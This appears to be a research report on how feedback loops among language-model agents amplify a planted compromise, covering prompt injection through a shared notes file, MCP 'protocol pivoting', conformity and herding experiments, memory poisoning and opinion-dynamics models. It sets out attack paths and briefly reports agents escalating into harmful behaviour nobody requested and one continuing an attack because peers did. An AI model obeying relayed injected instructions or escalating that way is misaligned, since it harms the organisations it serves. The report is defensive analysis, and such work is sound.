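# Feedback loops between AI agents that amplify a compromise

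## What is a feedback loop between AI agents?

A feedback loop between AI agents occurs when one agent's output passes through other agents, or through a file or memory they share, and returns to the first agent as input. If the returning material reinforces what the agent was already doing, a small fault can grow with each pass. The fault may be an accidental error, or it may be a false claim or malicious instruction that an attacker planted in one agent. Security researchers worry about planted faults because an attacker who reaches a single weakly protected agent might end up steering the whole group.

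The study of feedback loops between agents draws on computer security to explain how attackers get in, and on dynamical systems theory to explain how disturbances grow or die away. Much of the published work on groups of agents describes compromises that spread from one agent to the next and never return to an earlier one. This one-way spread is also dangerous, but it isn't a feedback loop, and much of the difficulty is in telling the two apart.

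### Agents and the channels between them

In this report, an agent is a language model that acts through tools (such as a web browser or an email account), keeps some state from one step to the next, and can send messages. A multi-agent system is several agents that exchange messages or share files, memory or tools. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a "systematisation of knowledge" covering 197 works on the security of such systems, requires a multi-agent system to have at least two separately addressable participants whose outputs can affect one another. Three agents that run on the same underlying model therefore count as three participants, while a pipeline that drafts, criticises and revises inside a single participant is not a multi-agent system, however many model calls it makes.

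Agents can influence one another by sending direct messages, or by writing to a shared memory or file that other agents read later, perhaps much later. They can also vote, which merges several outputs into one decision that every agent then treats as settled. And one agent can delegate a task to another, sometimes along with permission to use a tool or a password. Shared memory and files deserve particular suspicion because, as Yang and colleagues point out, stored material can bring an influence back after the exchange that produced it has ended. A loop through a file is also easier to miss than a loop of messages, because the agents don't address each other directly and so the loop doesn't show up on a diagram of who talks to whom.

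Attackers usually get in through prompt injection. A language model receives both instructions and data as text, so an agent can mistake a sentence in a web page it was only meant to read for a command and obey it. The first false claim or malicious instruction to enter the system is called the seed. An agent is compromised once its output serves the attacker or passes on the planted falsehood, even if nobody has tampered with the model itself. An agent that quotes the seed only to reject it is not compromised.

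Yang and colleagues also consider attackers who already have some access to the system, through an ordinary user account, control of one of the participating agents, or control of shared components such as the coordinator or the memory store. Wherever an injection enters, it may stay with the agent that first reads it. It may also pass to other agents, persist in shared state, sway a vote, or gain authority when one agent delegates to another.

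### Positive and negative feedback

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) defines a feedback loop as a cycle in which a system's output becomes part of its input, and notes that the cycle can either amplify or dampen the system's behaviour. Amplification is called positive feedback and dampening is called negative feedback. The terms refer to the direction of the effect, not to whether it is good or bad. A thermostat works by negative feedback, because a warm room switches the heating off. A microphone too close to its own loudspeaker howls because of positive feedback.

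They count feedback loops, along with chaos and abrupt changes of state, among the instabilities of dynamical systems, which are systems described by equations for how their variables change over time. If the agents learn, their strategies are among those variables. If they don't, the variables are the agents' actions and the state of their surroundings. An agent whose model never changes can still take part in a loop, because the messages and files around it change and its next output depends on them.

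A positive feedback loop exists when an agent's output returns to that agent and strengthens the behaviour that produced it. If the output does not return, the case is a one-way cascade, however large it is. For example, a compromised agent that broadcasts a falsehood to a hundred readers greatly amplifies the initial compromise without feedback. If the output returns but does not strengthen the behaviour, the feedback may be negative, or the agents may be repeating themselves.

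### Three agents and a notes file

Suppose a company uses three agents to write briefings on software it might buy. A research agent searches the web and records what it finds in a shared notes file. A writing agent turns the notes into a draft. A reviewing agent checks the draft against the notes and approves it. Then the research agent reads a web page where an attacker claims that a software library passed an independent security audit that never took place.

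In the simplest arrangement the claim moves in one direction:

web page → research agent → notes file → writing agent → reviewing agent → briefing

The research agent notes that, according to the vendor's page, the library passed an audit. The writing agent drops "according to the vendor's page" to save space. The reviewing agent compares the draft with the notes, finds the audit mentioned there, and approves the draft. A false claim has now passed through three agents and reached a human reader without the attribution, which was the only sign that it might be wrong. But the research agent hasn't changed, and if it reads the same page tomorrow, it will write the same cautious note.

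Now add a return path. The reviewing agent copies each approved claim back into the notes file as a settled fact, and the research agent reads the file before it starts a new search:

web page → research agent → notes file → writing agent → reviewing agent → notes file → research agent → and round again

In the second round, the research agent reads its own claim in the file, now approved by the reviewing agent and without the original caution. This makes it more confident in its mistake, so it skips the search that might have revealed that no audit report exists. It records the audit as established and perhaps relies on it to recommend the library for another product. The writing agent then has two entries that agree, and the reviewing agent has more notes that support the draft. After a few rounds, the file contains several statements that look like independent support but all come from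 one web page.

Both arrangements have the shared file, but there is a loop only when the research agent reads the file as well as writing to it. A loop can also correct a claim instead of amplifying it. If the reviewing agent looks for the audit report itself, finds none and records that in the file, the research agent reads the correction and drops the claim. The path is still closed, but the feedback is now negative. How far an uncorrected claim grows depends on the loop gain, the fraction of a deviation that comes back after one trip around the loop.

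### The 2010 flash crash

Automated agents formed feedback loops of this kind well before language models could use tools. The standard example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010. According to Hammond and colleagues, the US stock market lost approximately $1 trillion in 15 minutes, while trading volume was almost eight times what it had been at the same time the previous day. They attribute that volume to high-frequency trading algorithms, which buy and sell far faster than a person can.

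In a market loop, the channel is the price, so the programs don't need to send each other messages. One program sells, and the price falls. Other programs react by selling, and the original seller receives the even lower price as new input.

The crash is an imperfect example of a feedback loop. Hammond and colleagues introduce it as a case in which trading algorithms entered an unexpected feedback loop, but in their case study they cite Kirilenko and colleagues (2017) to say that the algorithms did not cause the crash, though they contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market. They also mention in a footnote that programs with similar strategies may all sell at once because they read the same signal, which does not require a feedback loop.

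*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies whose agents deal with other companies' agents, describes how simultaneous reactions can turn into a loop. A seller cuts a price slightly, and a large population of shopping agents switches to that seller. So far the agents have only responded to a common signal. It becomes a loop when the seller responds to the rush and all the agents act on that response as a new signal. A crash may well involve both simultaneous selling and feedback, and a chart of falling prices will not show how much of each there was.

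In 2011, two pricing bots on Amazon formed a simple feedback loop. They kept adjusting their prices in response to each other until both were offering a biology textbook for $24 million. Each bot used the other's price as input, so its own output came back to it after one step. Ordinary pricing rules started this loop without any attack, though an attacker can exploit a loop like it.

Hammond and colleagues emphasise the speed of flash crashes. They note that feedback loops also figure in accounts of military conflict and ecological disaster, but those give people more time to react. Competition pushes traders towards programs that act faster than their human overseers, who then respond late when something goes wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that language models had no part in the 2010 crash, and says the new element with AI agents is that comparable speed and scale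 could occur outside high-frequency trading. The analogy is limited because amplification is harder to establish in the claims and instructions that language-model agents pass to each other than in a price, which is a single number that anyone can see rise or fall.

### Cascading failures in OWASP's list

Security practitioners are more likely to speak of "cascading failures". The term is semi-official because OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a non-profit known for its ranked lists of software risks, included Cascading Failures as the eighth entry (ASI08) in its list for agents, published in December 2025. The launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, summarises the entry as false signals that cascade through automated pipelines with escalating impact.

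In *OWASP ASI08 Says Your Multi-Agent System Needs Cascade Detection*, the developer Nicolas Fainstein attributes to OWASP a fuller definition, in which a cascading failure occurs when a single fault spreads across autonomous agents and "compounds into system-wide harm". The fault can be a hallucination (a falsehood the model made up), a malicious input, a corrupted tool or a poisoned memory. OWASP's initial draft of the entry, *ASI08*, similarly describes an error that passes from one agent to another and leads to compound failures.

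The notes-file example fits that definition with or without the return path, because the false audit starts as a single fault, spreads across agents and does harm at the end. The word "compounds" doesn't require a loop, since a fault can also compound by reaching more agents or by setting off a more damaging action at each step.

Commentaries on the entry also treat it as covering more than feedback loops. Fainstein lists feedback loops, in which two agents' outputs become each other's inputs, as one of three ways a failure spreads. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI08*, a security vendor's glossary page, lists a feedback loop between agents alongside a tainted software release that a coordinating agent pushes out to every agent connected to it, which is one-way. Snyk, a security company, distinguishes the category in *Cascading Failures* by how a fault fans out, wherever it began. That description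 fits a branching tree at least as well as a loop.

The breadth of the label "cascading failure" makes sense for a checklist, since a company will want to stop both kinds of failure. But it also makes the label weak evidence of feedback, because an incident can be called a cascading failure even if nothing ever returned to the agent where it started.

### Is it only prompt injection under another name?

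Feedback loops between AI agents may not need a name of their own. Markus Vervier, a researcher at the security firm X41 D-Sec, raised this kind of doubt about demonstrations by Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security specialist, that made the news in October 2026. Mohiuddin had shown how malicious instructions could pass from agent to agent inside organisations. His attacks involve the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic launched in 2024 for connecting AI systems to tools and data.

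Mohiuddin calls the technique protocol pivoting. An agent picks up a malicious instruction from material it is processing and passes it to the next agent as ordinary work. The next agent carries out the instruction because it came from a trusted agent, though it might have refused the same instruction from an unknown source. In some scenarios the chain ends with a server sending requests to internal addresses that outsiders cannot reach. According to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*, Mohiuddin demonstrated such attacks on systems connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase, Weaviate, Rapid7, a French government digital service and the US federal government. The flaw in Google's tool scored 8 out of 10 for severity, and the one in Rapid7's scored 2.7. According to the same report, Vervier considers protocol pivoting essentially a form of prompt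 injection.

He has a strong point about these cases. Google's tool followed redirects without properly checking where they led, and Rapid7's let an attacker insert data into a query. According to an analysis quoted in a French account, *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, the underlying flaws are long known and their fixes have not changed in 20 years.

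The movement is also one-way. The abstract of *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, Mohiuddin's proposal to the internet's standards body, describes a "lateral-movement pattern", the security term for an intruder working from one machine to the next inside a network. The preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (2026) outlines an escalation from MCP to A2A (Google's protocol for communication between agents), another from A2A to MCP, and a chain in which text from one protocol influences behaviour in another. It presents the two escalations as separate scenarios, though one could imagine joining them into a loop.

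Even relaying an injection between agents can add to its effect. Yang and colleagues warn that a failure in a multi-agent setting is easy to mistake for one that depends on interaction, and they propose removing the relation between the agents to see how the effect changes. If it stays much the same, they call it inherited. If it survives but becomes less likely, less persistent or less harmful, or has less reach or privilege, interaction had amplified it. If it disappears, the combination of agents or steps had created it. They exclude harms such as collusion or vote rigging because these are themselves relations between agents, so the comparison makes no sense.

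Protocol pivoting seems to pass this test whenever the last agent would have refused the attacker's direct request. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP*, notes that each component on the route may formally be performing its normal function. So Vervier can be right about the mechanism even though the arrangement of agents also affects the damage.

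To isolate a feedback loop, the comparison has to remove only the return path, by stopping the research agent from reading the approved claims while leaving the notes, the draft and the review unchanged. If we cut all contact between the research agent and the other two agents, the false audit would stop spreading in both versions of the example, and we couldn't distinguish a chain from a loop.

The page, the seed and the success of the first deception are then identical in the two runs. If the research agent grows surer of the audit only when it can read the approvals, the injection can't explain the difference. The growth in confidence comes from how the agents are connected, and an honest misreading of a genuine web page could also have started it. That result would show that a loop is more than an injection under another name. It would not show that such loops are common, and Mohiuddin's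 demonstrations can't establish how common they are because they are relays.

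## How does one agent's output reinforce another's behaviour?

When the research agent reads its claim about the security audit again, no agent has learned anything new about the library. The loop strengthens the claim only if the returning text gives the agents another reason to continue what they were doing. They may take it as agreement, a sign of popularity, settled knowledge, an order, or pressure to finish a task. Each mechanism depends on something different in the agents, so weakening one may not affect the others.

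### Agreement

The research agent may count the reviewing agent's approval as a second report of the audit, although it only restates the first.

An agent that treats copies of one report as independent can become much too confident. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the audit happened, and a single report on such matters is right 65% of the time. One report that it happened then puts the probability at 65%, and three independent reports that agree raise it to about 86%. Three copies of one report leave it at 65%, so the agent would overestimate the probability by about 21 points.

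Reinforcement between agents can be hard to spot in a system's code. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) describes an agent that uses a tool to get a second model's judgement on whether to take an action. The system records the answer as an observation because it arrives through a tool call, as information from the outside world would, but the second model produced it without observing anything.

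Language models respond to repetition alone. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) asked six small open-weight models (which anyone can download) multiple-choice questions, then asked again after inserting six lines that asserted the same wrong answer. When the lines had no speaker, the models abandoned 66.5% of their initially correct answers, compared with 10.3% when they were only asked to double-check. Attributing the lines to a panel of expert professors raised the figure to 79.4%, while attributing them to numbered people lowered it to 57.4%. Rewording each line made almost no difference. So an approved sentence in the file could be enough to influence the research agent, even if the reviewing agent has no special standing with it.

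Other studies present the wrong answer as the view of the model's peers. An early one, *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), introduced BenchForm, a benchmark for conformity in multi-agent systems. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) then compared harmful and useful conformity by showing four open-weight models the answers of six simulated peers. The models gave up 15.6% of their correct answers when the peers were split and 62.9% when all six agreed on a wrong answer. Unanimous correct peers had a much smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models fixed from 32.7% to 51.5%. If agents in a loop behave like this, a false claim will spread more easily than a correction. Some of the gap may arise because the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder.

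The size of the effect varies widely. In the same study, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5% of its correct answers when unanimous peers gave wrong ones, while Gemma-2-9B abandoned only 18.4%. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested 12 open-weight models against seven unanimous peers and found average conformity of 13.3%. It rose to 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group, such as fellow AI assistants, and fell to 7.6% when they belonged to another. Asking the models to reason before answering cut average conformity from 13.3% to 6.7%. All these experiments script the peers' answers, so they measure how strongly an agent reacts to a message it receives. They don't test the rest of the loop, because the agent's output never goes back to its peers.

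Agreement stops amplifying a claim when an agent can tell a restatement from new evidence, and this ability seems to depend on the model. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), two small models acting as judges accepted far more false claims when the number of reports rose from one to three, and they ignored a note saying that the copies shared a source. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note, but it accepted 100% of false claims after three differently worded reports, compared with 76% after three identical ones. This is a problem here because the writing agent's job is to reword things.

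Telling agents to count each source once can make their estimates better or worse. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested this instruction on four recent models, using artificial problems whose correct probability could be calculated. The instruction moved Claude Haiku 5.5 closer to the correct probability when reports from one source were exact copies, but further away when the reports' errors were independent. When errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction perfectly and their estimates got worse, because they discarded good evidence. A reviewing agent that looks for the audit report itself avoids this problem because it brings in evidence of its own.

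### Copies of one model as reviewers

A second opinion is worth less if both agents tend to make the same mistakes, and agents that run on the same model often do. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined Fermi estimation, in which a model makes rough guesses at quantities. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, where 1 would mean that they always moved together. If ρ is the correlation between errors, then k estimates carry as much information as

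k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.906, thirty answers from one model are worth about 1.1 independent answers.

Using different models helps less than expected because their errors are still correlated. The same study found a correlation of 0.591, which by the same formula would make thirty different models equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. For larger models, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.771 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It puts the typical figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

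It isn't clear whether choosing models from different companies solves this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared error between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and also between models that were individually more accurate. The Fermi study found no clear difference between same-family pairs and other pairs, but it measured shared error differently. It correlates numerical errors, while the 2025 study counts how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong.

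Shared error weakens the review that might have turned the feedback negative, but it is not itself feedback, because two copies can make the same mistake without any contact. I think it is fair to extrapolate that a web page that deceives one copy has a good chance of deceiving the next, though none of these studies planted a claim.

### Counts, votes and reputation

Suppose the notes file ranks its entries by how often agents have endorsed them. The false audit gets two early endorsements and moves to the top, where more agents open it and some endorse it too. This can happen whenever agents can't read everything and the tally affects what they read or how they judge it, even if no agent becomes more certain about the audit.

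In October 2026, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues tested this in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They adapted Music Lab, a 2006 study in which people chose unfamiliar songs, either seeing or not seeing what earlier listeners had downloaded. Each agent picked four titles from 48 newly generated songs, read their lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. Each recommendation added one to the song's count before the next agent took its turn.

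The experiment used 13 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, with 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in all. Each population used a single model, and its agents differed in their assigned age, gender, country and musical tastes. For each model, 1,440 agents chose without seeing any counts. The rest were split into 16 separate "worlds" of 720 agents each. In eight worlds, agents saw the counts beside randomly ordered titles (weak influence), and in the other eight they saw the titles ranked by count (strong influence). All counts started at zero.

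Hashemi and colleagues measured how far each world moved from independent judgement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(i) log [p(i) / q(i)]

Here p(i) is song i's share of recommendations in a world with counts, and q(i) is its share among agents who saw no counts. D is zero when the two sets of shares match. Every model diverged under both kinds of influence. The average divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human figure under strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far. Models that do not reason before answering diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence.

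The outcomes also became hard to predict. Under strong influence, a song's share differed between parallel worlds by 8.6 times as much, on average, as it did between groups that saw no counts. The first 30 agents in a world largely determined what followed, as these correlations from Hashemi and colleagues show:

| Population | Final popularity and independent appeal, weak influence | Same, strong influence | First 30 choosers and all later ones, weak influence | Same, strong influence |
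|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.740 | 0.557 | 0.316 | 0.723 |
| Reasoning models | 0.738 | 0.689 | 0.878 | 0.882 |
| Non-reasoning models | 0.487 | 0.336 | 0.866 | 0.932 |

Human crowds tended to recover from a bad start. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, choices in the second half matched the songs' independent appeal better than those in the first half. Under strong influence, the correlation between human choices and independent appeal rose from 0.575 to 0.660. Among the models, this correlation rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change under strong influence was near zero. Even the less easily swayed models did not reliably correct themselves, though they might have in a longer run.

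The human comparison is rough because people heard and downloaded songs, whereas the agents read lyrics and recommended songs. The comparison between agents that saw counts and agents that didn't is much firmer. It shows a loop that runs through the population, since each agent acts once and never sees its own recommendation come back. Early leads arose by chance and there was no attacker, so the experiment doesn't show the loop amplifying a compromise. An attacker who controlled the first few endorsements might well have steered the result.

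Shuffling the list is not enough to stop the herding, which also occurred under weak influence. Letting each agent assess 12 songs instead of four reduced the average divergence under strong influence from 1.19 to 0.75. The cleanest remedy would be to hide the tally until an agent has made its own judgement. The same applies to votes, because an agent that sees the running total can follow it.

Reputation adds another feedback loop if the system gives more weight to agents whose past claims won approval. The false audit would then increase the research agent's authority, and its next claim would carry more weight. Such authority may influence other agents' answers. When Qu and colleagues gave one of six divided peers a title such as "team leader", the share of correct answers that models abandoned rose from 15.6% to 20.6%.

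### Shared memory and files

For a stored claim to grow, an agent has to retrieve it, rely on it, and write something back that supports it.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, isolated the loop by giving a single agent a store of records that it could add to but not delete from. Suppose the agent reads k records at random before each answer, and a small share f of the store is false. It reads a false record with probability about kf. If it then repeats the falsehood with probability γ, its new record is false with probability about γkf. The false share grows when γkf exceeds f, which gives their threshold of γ > 1/k. An agent that reads ten records at a time therefore needs to repeat a lone false record only slightly more than one time in ten for the false share to grow.

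With no outside checks on the store, this threshold predicted the direction of drift in 353 of 360 runs on facts from Wikidata. Most stores ended up either nearly free of falsehoods or full of them. Falsehoods also took over in 85% of runs with stronger models, at what Chen and colleagues call frontier scale, including all 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Chen and colleagues had predicted less than half. Their main runs started with a store that was already nine-tenths false, so these rates reflect whether an agent can recover more than how falsehoods grow from a small initial share. The same split between outcomes also appeared when the false share started at 10%.

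The research agent would be less likely to repeat the false audit if it already had some knowledge of the library. In Chen and colleagues' tests, models copied from a store of unanimously false records 71% of the time for the facts they had the least prior knowledge of, and 41% for those they had the most. Adding verified records also helped, and their timing mattered more than their number because the first few steps largely set the direction. Admitting only new records that were consistent with the old ones backfired because it protected the majority position, whether true or false. The reviewing agent does much the same when it checks the draft against the notes.

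Deleting the original claim may come too late if the agent has already acted on it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a mistaken rule shapes an agent's actions, and how the record of those actions then leads the agent to infer the same rule again. Suppose the research agent concludes that vendors' pages are reliable evidence of audits. It stops searching once it finds one, and its log fills with searches that ended there without any apparent trouble. If someone deletes the rule, the agent can infer it again from the log. The paper reports associations between earlier and later rules that fit this account but do not prove it.

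Their remedy keeps the record of what happened and discards the inferred rules after each task. With the model Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, this raised the success rate to 54.7%, from 42.7% when the agent stored its rules. The remedy is incomplete because a bad rule can still affect the record.

An agent also often fails to notice that its memory is wrong. *MemDoctor* (2026) reports that 80% of the distortions experimenters planted in an agent's memory remained at the end of the dialogue, and that 97% of the agent's wrong answers cited the tainted record. Without feedback on its answers, the model found nothing wrong in two thirds of these cases. The experiment shows that distortions persist, which they must do before they can grow, but it does not show them growing.

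### Relayed instructions that come back

An instruction can also return to the agent that first received it. Suppose the vendor's page tells readers to recommend the library and ask their colleagues to do the same. The research agent copies this into the notes as a task, the writing agent carries it out, and the reviewing agent records it as team policy. When the research agent next opens the notes, it finds the vendor's request presented as an internal rule.

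This depends on more conditions than the spread of a claim does. Each agent has to obey text from other agents, and the request to pass the instruction on has to survive every rewriting. The path must also lead back to the first recipient. The returning instruction then adds something only if it makes that agent act more often or more boldly than it would have anyway, perhaps because the order now seems to come from a trusted agent. Mohiuddin's demonstrations relied on that kind of trust, although his chains ran in one direction.

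*Mind Viruses* (2026) describes an exchange in which an agent called Fern sends another, Grove, the record of an earlier conversation about the idea that agents deserve moral consideration. According to that record, one agent had deliberately kept phrases such as "pass this forward", while another had removed them and accepted that some recipients would not pass the idea on. An agent in the middle of a chain can therefore weaken it by rewriting the message. The exchange shows the idea reaching a new agent but not returning to the one that first held it. The evidence for such a return is weaker than the evidence for the other mechanisms, although a message did circulate among agents at Microsoft.

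The returning instruction would lose most of its influence if agents treated shared notes as information and took orders only from a separate channel. A label recording where the instruction first entered the system would also let the research agent recognise that it came from the vendor.

### Pressure between agents

In the last mechanism, one agent responds to another's output with a demand. The writing agent asks for proof of the audit, and the research agent reports that it can't find any. Because the writing agent has instructions to deliver a finished briefing, it rejects each such report and asks again more firmly, until the research agent offers the vendor's page as proof. This can happen even if neither agent believed the claim at the start.

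*Emergent Cyber Behavior*, published in March 2026 by the security company Irregular, found that when collaborating agents cannot proceed, the feedback loop between them can escalate into harmful behaviour that no human asked for. Agents can also follow each other's example. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* mentions an agent that cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

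The loop depends on one agent refusing to accept failure and the other giving way, which may be more likely in long conversations. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) found that in some of more than 2,500 conversations between agents, an agent dropped its assigned role and began to mirror its partner. This happened in up to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the task, and in 32.8% of those with advanced reasoning models. It appeared as conversations grew longer, from about seven agent turns onwards. A reviewing agent that takes on the writer's role in this way stops checking the writer's work.

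Requiring structured responses at chosen points reduced the mirroring to 9%. The simplest remedy for the pressure itself is to let the research agent close a task with "no evidence found" and to send the matter to a person after a fixed number of retries, so that the writing agent has no failed task to hand back.

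## When does a small compromise grow, and when does it die out?

Whether the false audit stays a small mistake depends on how much of it returns to the research agent after each pass through the loop.

### Loop gain

Suppose the vendor's page raises the research agent's confidence in the audit by 5 percentage points, and each rise feeds back through the notes file to cause another half as large. The first pass through the loop adds 2.5 points, the next adds 1.25, and so on. The additions shrink quickly enough that the total levels off at 10 points, twice the rise from the page alone.

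The fraction that comes back is the loop gain, g. When g is between 0 and 1, the total effect as a multiple of the first is

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g)

A gain of 0.5 doubles the effect, and a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by 10. Small changes matter most when the gain is high. Going from 0.5 to 0.55 adds about 11% to the total, while going from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it.

When g is exactly 1, each trip adds as much as the last, and when g is above 1, each trip adds more. The growth continues until it reaches a limit, because confidence can't exceed 100% and a team has only so many agents to compromise. Chen and colleagues' threshold for a memory store is also the point where the loop gain passes 1.

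If the reviewing agent corrects the claim instead of approving it, the gain g is negative and the loop shrinks the effect. A gain of −0.5 reduces it to two thirds.

These totals assume the loop runs forever. With a gain of 0.9, the original effect and its first nine returns add up to only 6.5 times the original, so a short task can end before much of the amplification happens.

### A model of persuasion

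A group of agents that all read one another contains many loops at once, so we need a model that tracks every agent. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, use one that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990 to describe how people change their opinions in groups. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, an agent's next belief is a weighted average of its starting belief, its current belief and the beliefs of the agents it reads:

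b_i(t+1) = γ_i s_i + (1 − γ_i) α_i b_i(t) + (1 − γ_i)(1 − α_i) Σ_j w_ij b_j(t)

Here b_i(t) is agent i's belief in round t, from 0 (certain that the claim is false) to 1 (certain that it is true), and s_i is its starting belief. Its stubbornness γ_i is the weight it always gives to that starting belief. Of the remaining weight, a share α_i goes to its current belief and the rest goes to its peers. It gives each peer j an attention weight w_ij, and these weights add up to 1. With no stubbornness, this becomes the older DeGroot model, in which agents repeatedly average their own beliefs with their peers'.

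Now suppose an attacker controls one agent in a group of three and always asserts the false audit with a belief of 1. The two honest agents start at 0. Each puts a weight of 0.1 on its starting belief and 0.9 on the others, split equally between the attacker and its honest colleague. Since the honest agents are in the same position, they share the same belief x, which changes as follows:

x(t+1) = 0.9 × [0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × x(t)] = 0.45 + 0.45 x(t)

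The two honest agents reach 0.45 after one round, then 0.65, 0.74 and 0.78. They settle where x = 0.45 + 0.45x, so x = 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. If each honest agent saw the other fixed at 0, both would stop at 0.45. The attacker does the same thing in both cases, so the loop between the honest agents accounts for the extra 0.37.

The loop gain is 0.45, because 45% of any change in the pair's shared belief comes back to the pair in the next round. (A change in just one agent's belief returns through the other agent after two rounds, at 0.45², or about 0.20, of its original size. Both ways of counting give the same final beliefs.) The general solution Abedini and colleagues derive for a fully connected group has the same structure. It divides by 1 − ψ(1 − w_a), where ψ is the overall pull of an agent's peers and w_a is the share of attention that goes to the attacker, so the loop gain is ψ(1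 − w_a).

This gain stays below 1 whenever the attacker gets some attention, so the model has no threshold at which beliefs run away. The honest agents' final beliefs are always a weighted average of everyone's starting beliefs. If the honest agents have any stubbornness, the attacker moves their beliefs toward its own, but never all the way. If they have none, they end up at exactly the attacker's belief, because nothing pulls them back toward their starting beliefs. Paying the attacker less attention only delays this. For example, if agents with no stubbornness give the attacker a tenth of their attention and each other the rest, their beliefs reach 0.65 after ten rounds and keep rising.

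A higher loop gain doesn't always help the attacker. Suppose there are ten honest agents instead of two, and each still puts a weight of 0.9 on the others, split equally among them. The loop gain rises to 0.81, but the attacker gets only a tenth of that weight from each agent, and the honest agents settle at 0.47 instead of 0.82. The loop also amplifies the pull of the honest agents' own starting beliefs, which were correct.

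### How well does the persuasion model fit?

Abedini and colleagues tested the model on groups of four to eight agents, which discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds while one of them defended a wrong answer. After each round, every agent reported how likely it thought each option was. The agents never saw the equations; the researchers fitted the model to the agents' reports afterwards. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, the average fit for each of six language models was between 0.85 and 0.98. When the researchers fitted the model only to the first seven rounds and used it to predict the last three, the averages were between 0.77 and 0.97.

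The prediction is an easier test than it sounds, because beliefs usually settle within ten rounds and may move little in the last three. The prompts also scripted some of the behaviour. They told the most agreeable agents to shift their beliefs by 70–80% whenever a peer gave any reasoning, and the least agreeable to keep their beliefs unless a peer proved them wrong. An agent that follows such instructions will update its beliefs much like a weighted average. Still, the language model mattered as well as the honest agents' prompted traits. Depending on both, the attacker turned between 1% and 97% of answers from right to wrong in fully connected groups of six.

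Other researchers have had mixed results. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) found that the Friedkin–Johnsen and DeGroot models fitted DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 well but Mistral Large poorly. Abedini and colleagues also got their worst fit with a model from the same company, Ministral-3-14B. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) argues that good fits in small groups don't reveal which parts of the opinion models matter, and cites an experiment in which agents didn't reach the consensus that DeGroot averaging predicts.

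The persuasion model also assumes that agents convey their beliefs accurately. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that all four models it tested distorted opinions when conveying them. The GPT models exaggerated opinions in both directions, while Llama-4-Scout shifted them all downwards. In groups with no attachment to their starting beliefs, lopsided distortions built up into a confident but wrong consensus. Attachment to starting beliefs offset most of the distortion.

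Exaggeration could push the loop gain above 1, which is impossible in the Friedkin–Johnsen model. Suppose two agents each put a weight of 0.9 on the other, and each reads the other's opinion as 12% stronger than it is. The gain is then 0.9 × 1.12 = 1.008.

### A model of contagion

In the persuasion model, the attacker keeps sending messages throughout. But an agent may read a false claim on a web page only once, and after that the claim survives only if agents keep repeating it. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models this as an infection. In each round, an agent that has adopted the claim passes it with probability β to each agent that reads its output. It drops the claim with probability δ, perhaps because it checks the claim or forgets it.

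Let s_i(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the claim by round t, and let a_ij be 1 if agent i reads agent j and 0 if it doesn't. The probability that agent j passes the claim to agent i is then β a_ij s_j(t). If these attempts are independent, agent i escapes all of them with probability Π_j [1 − β a_ij s_j(t)], where Π means that we multiply the terms together. Adding the agents that keep the claim to those that newly adopt it gives

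s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + [1 − s_i(t)] × {1 − Π_j [1 − β a_ij s_j(t)]}

At the start, all the probabilities are small, so almost every agent is still open to the claim and hardly any agent hears it from two others at once. We can then ignore the products of small numbers, which leaves

s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ) I + βA] s(t)

where A is the matrix of all the a_ij, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves each agent's own probability unchanged. If we multiply by the same matrix again and again, its largest eigenvalue comes to dominate the result. Early growth per round is therefore about (1 − δ) + βρ(A), where ρ(A) is the spectral radius of A. The claim grows if this exceeds 1, which happens when

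βρ(A) > δ

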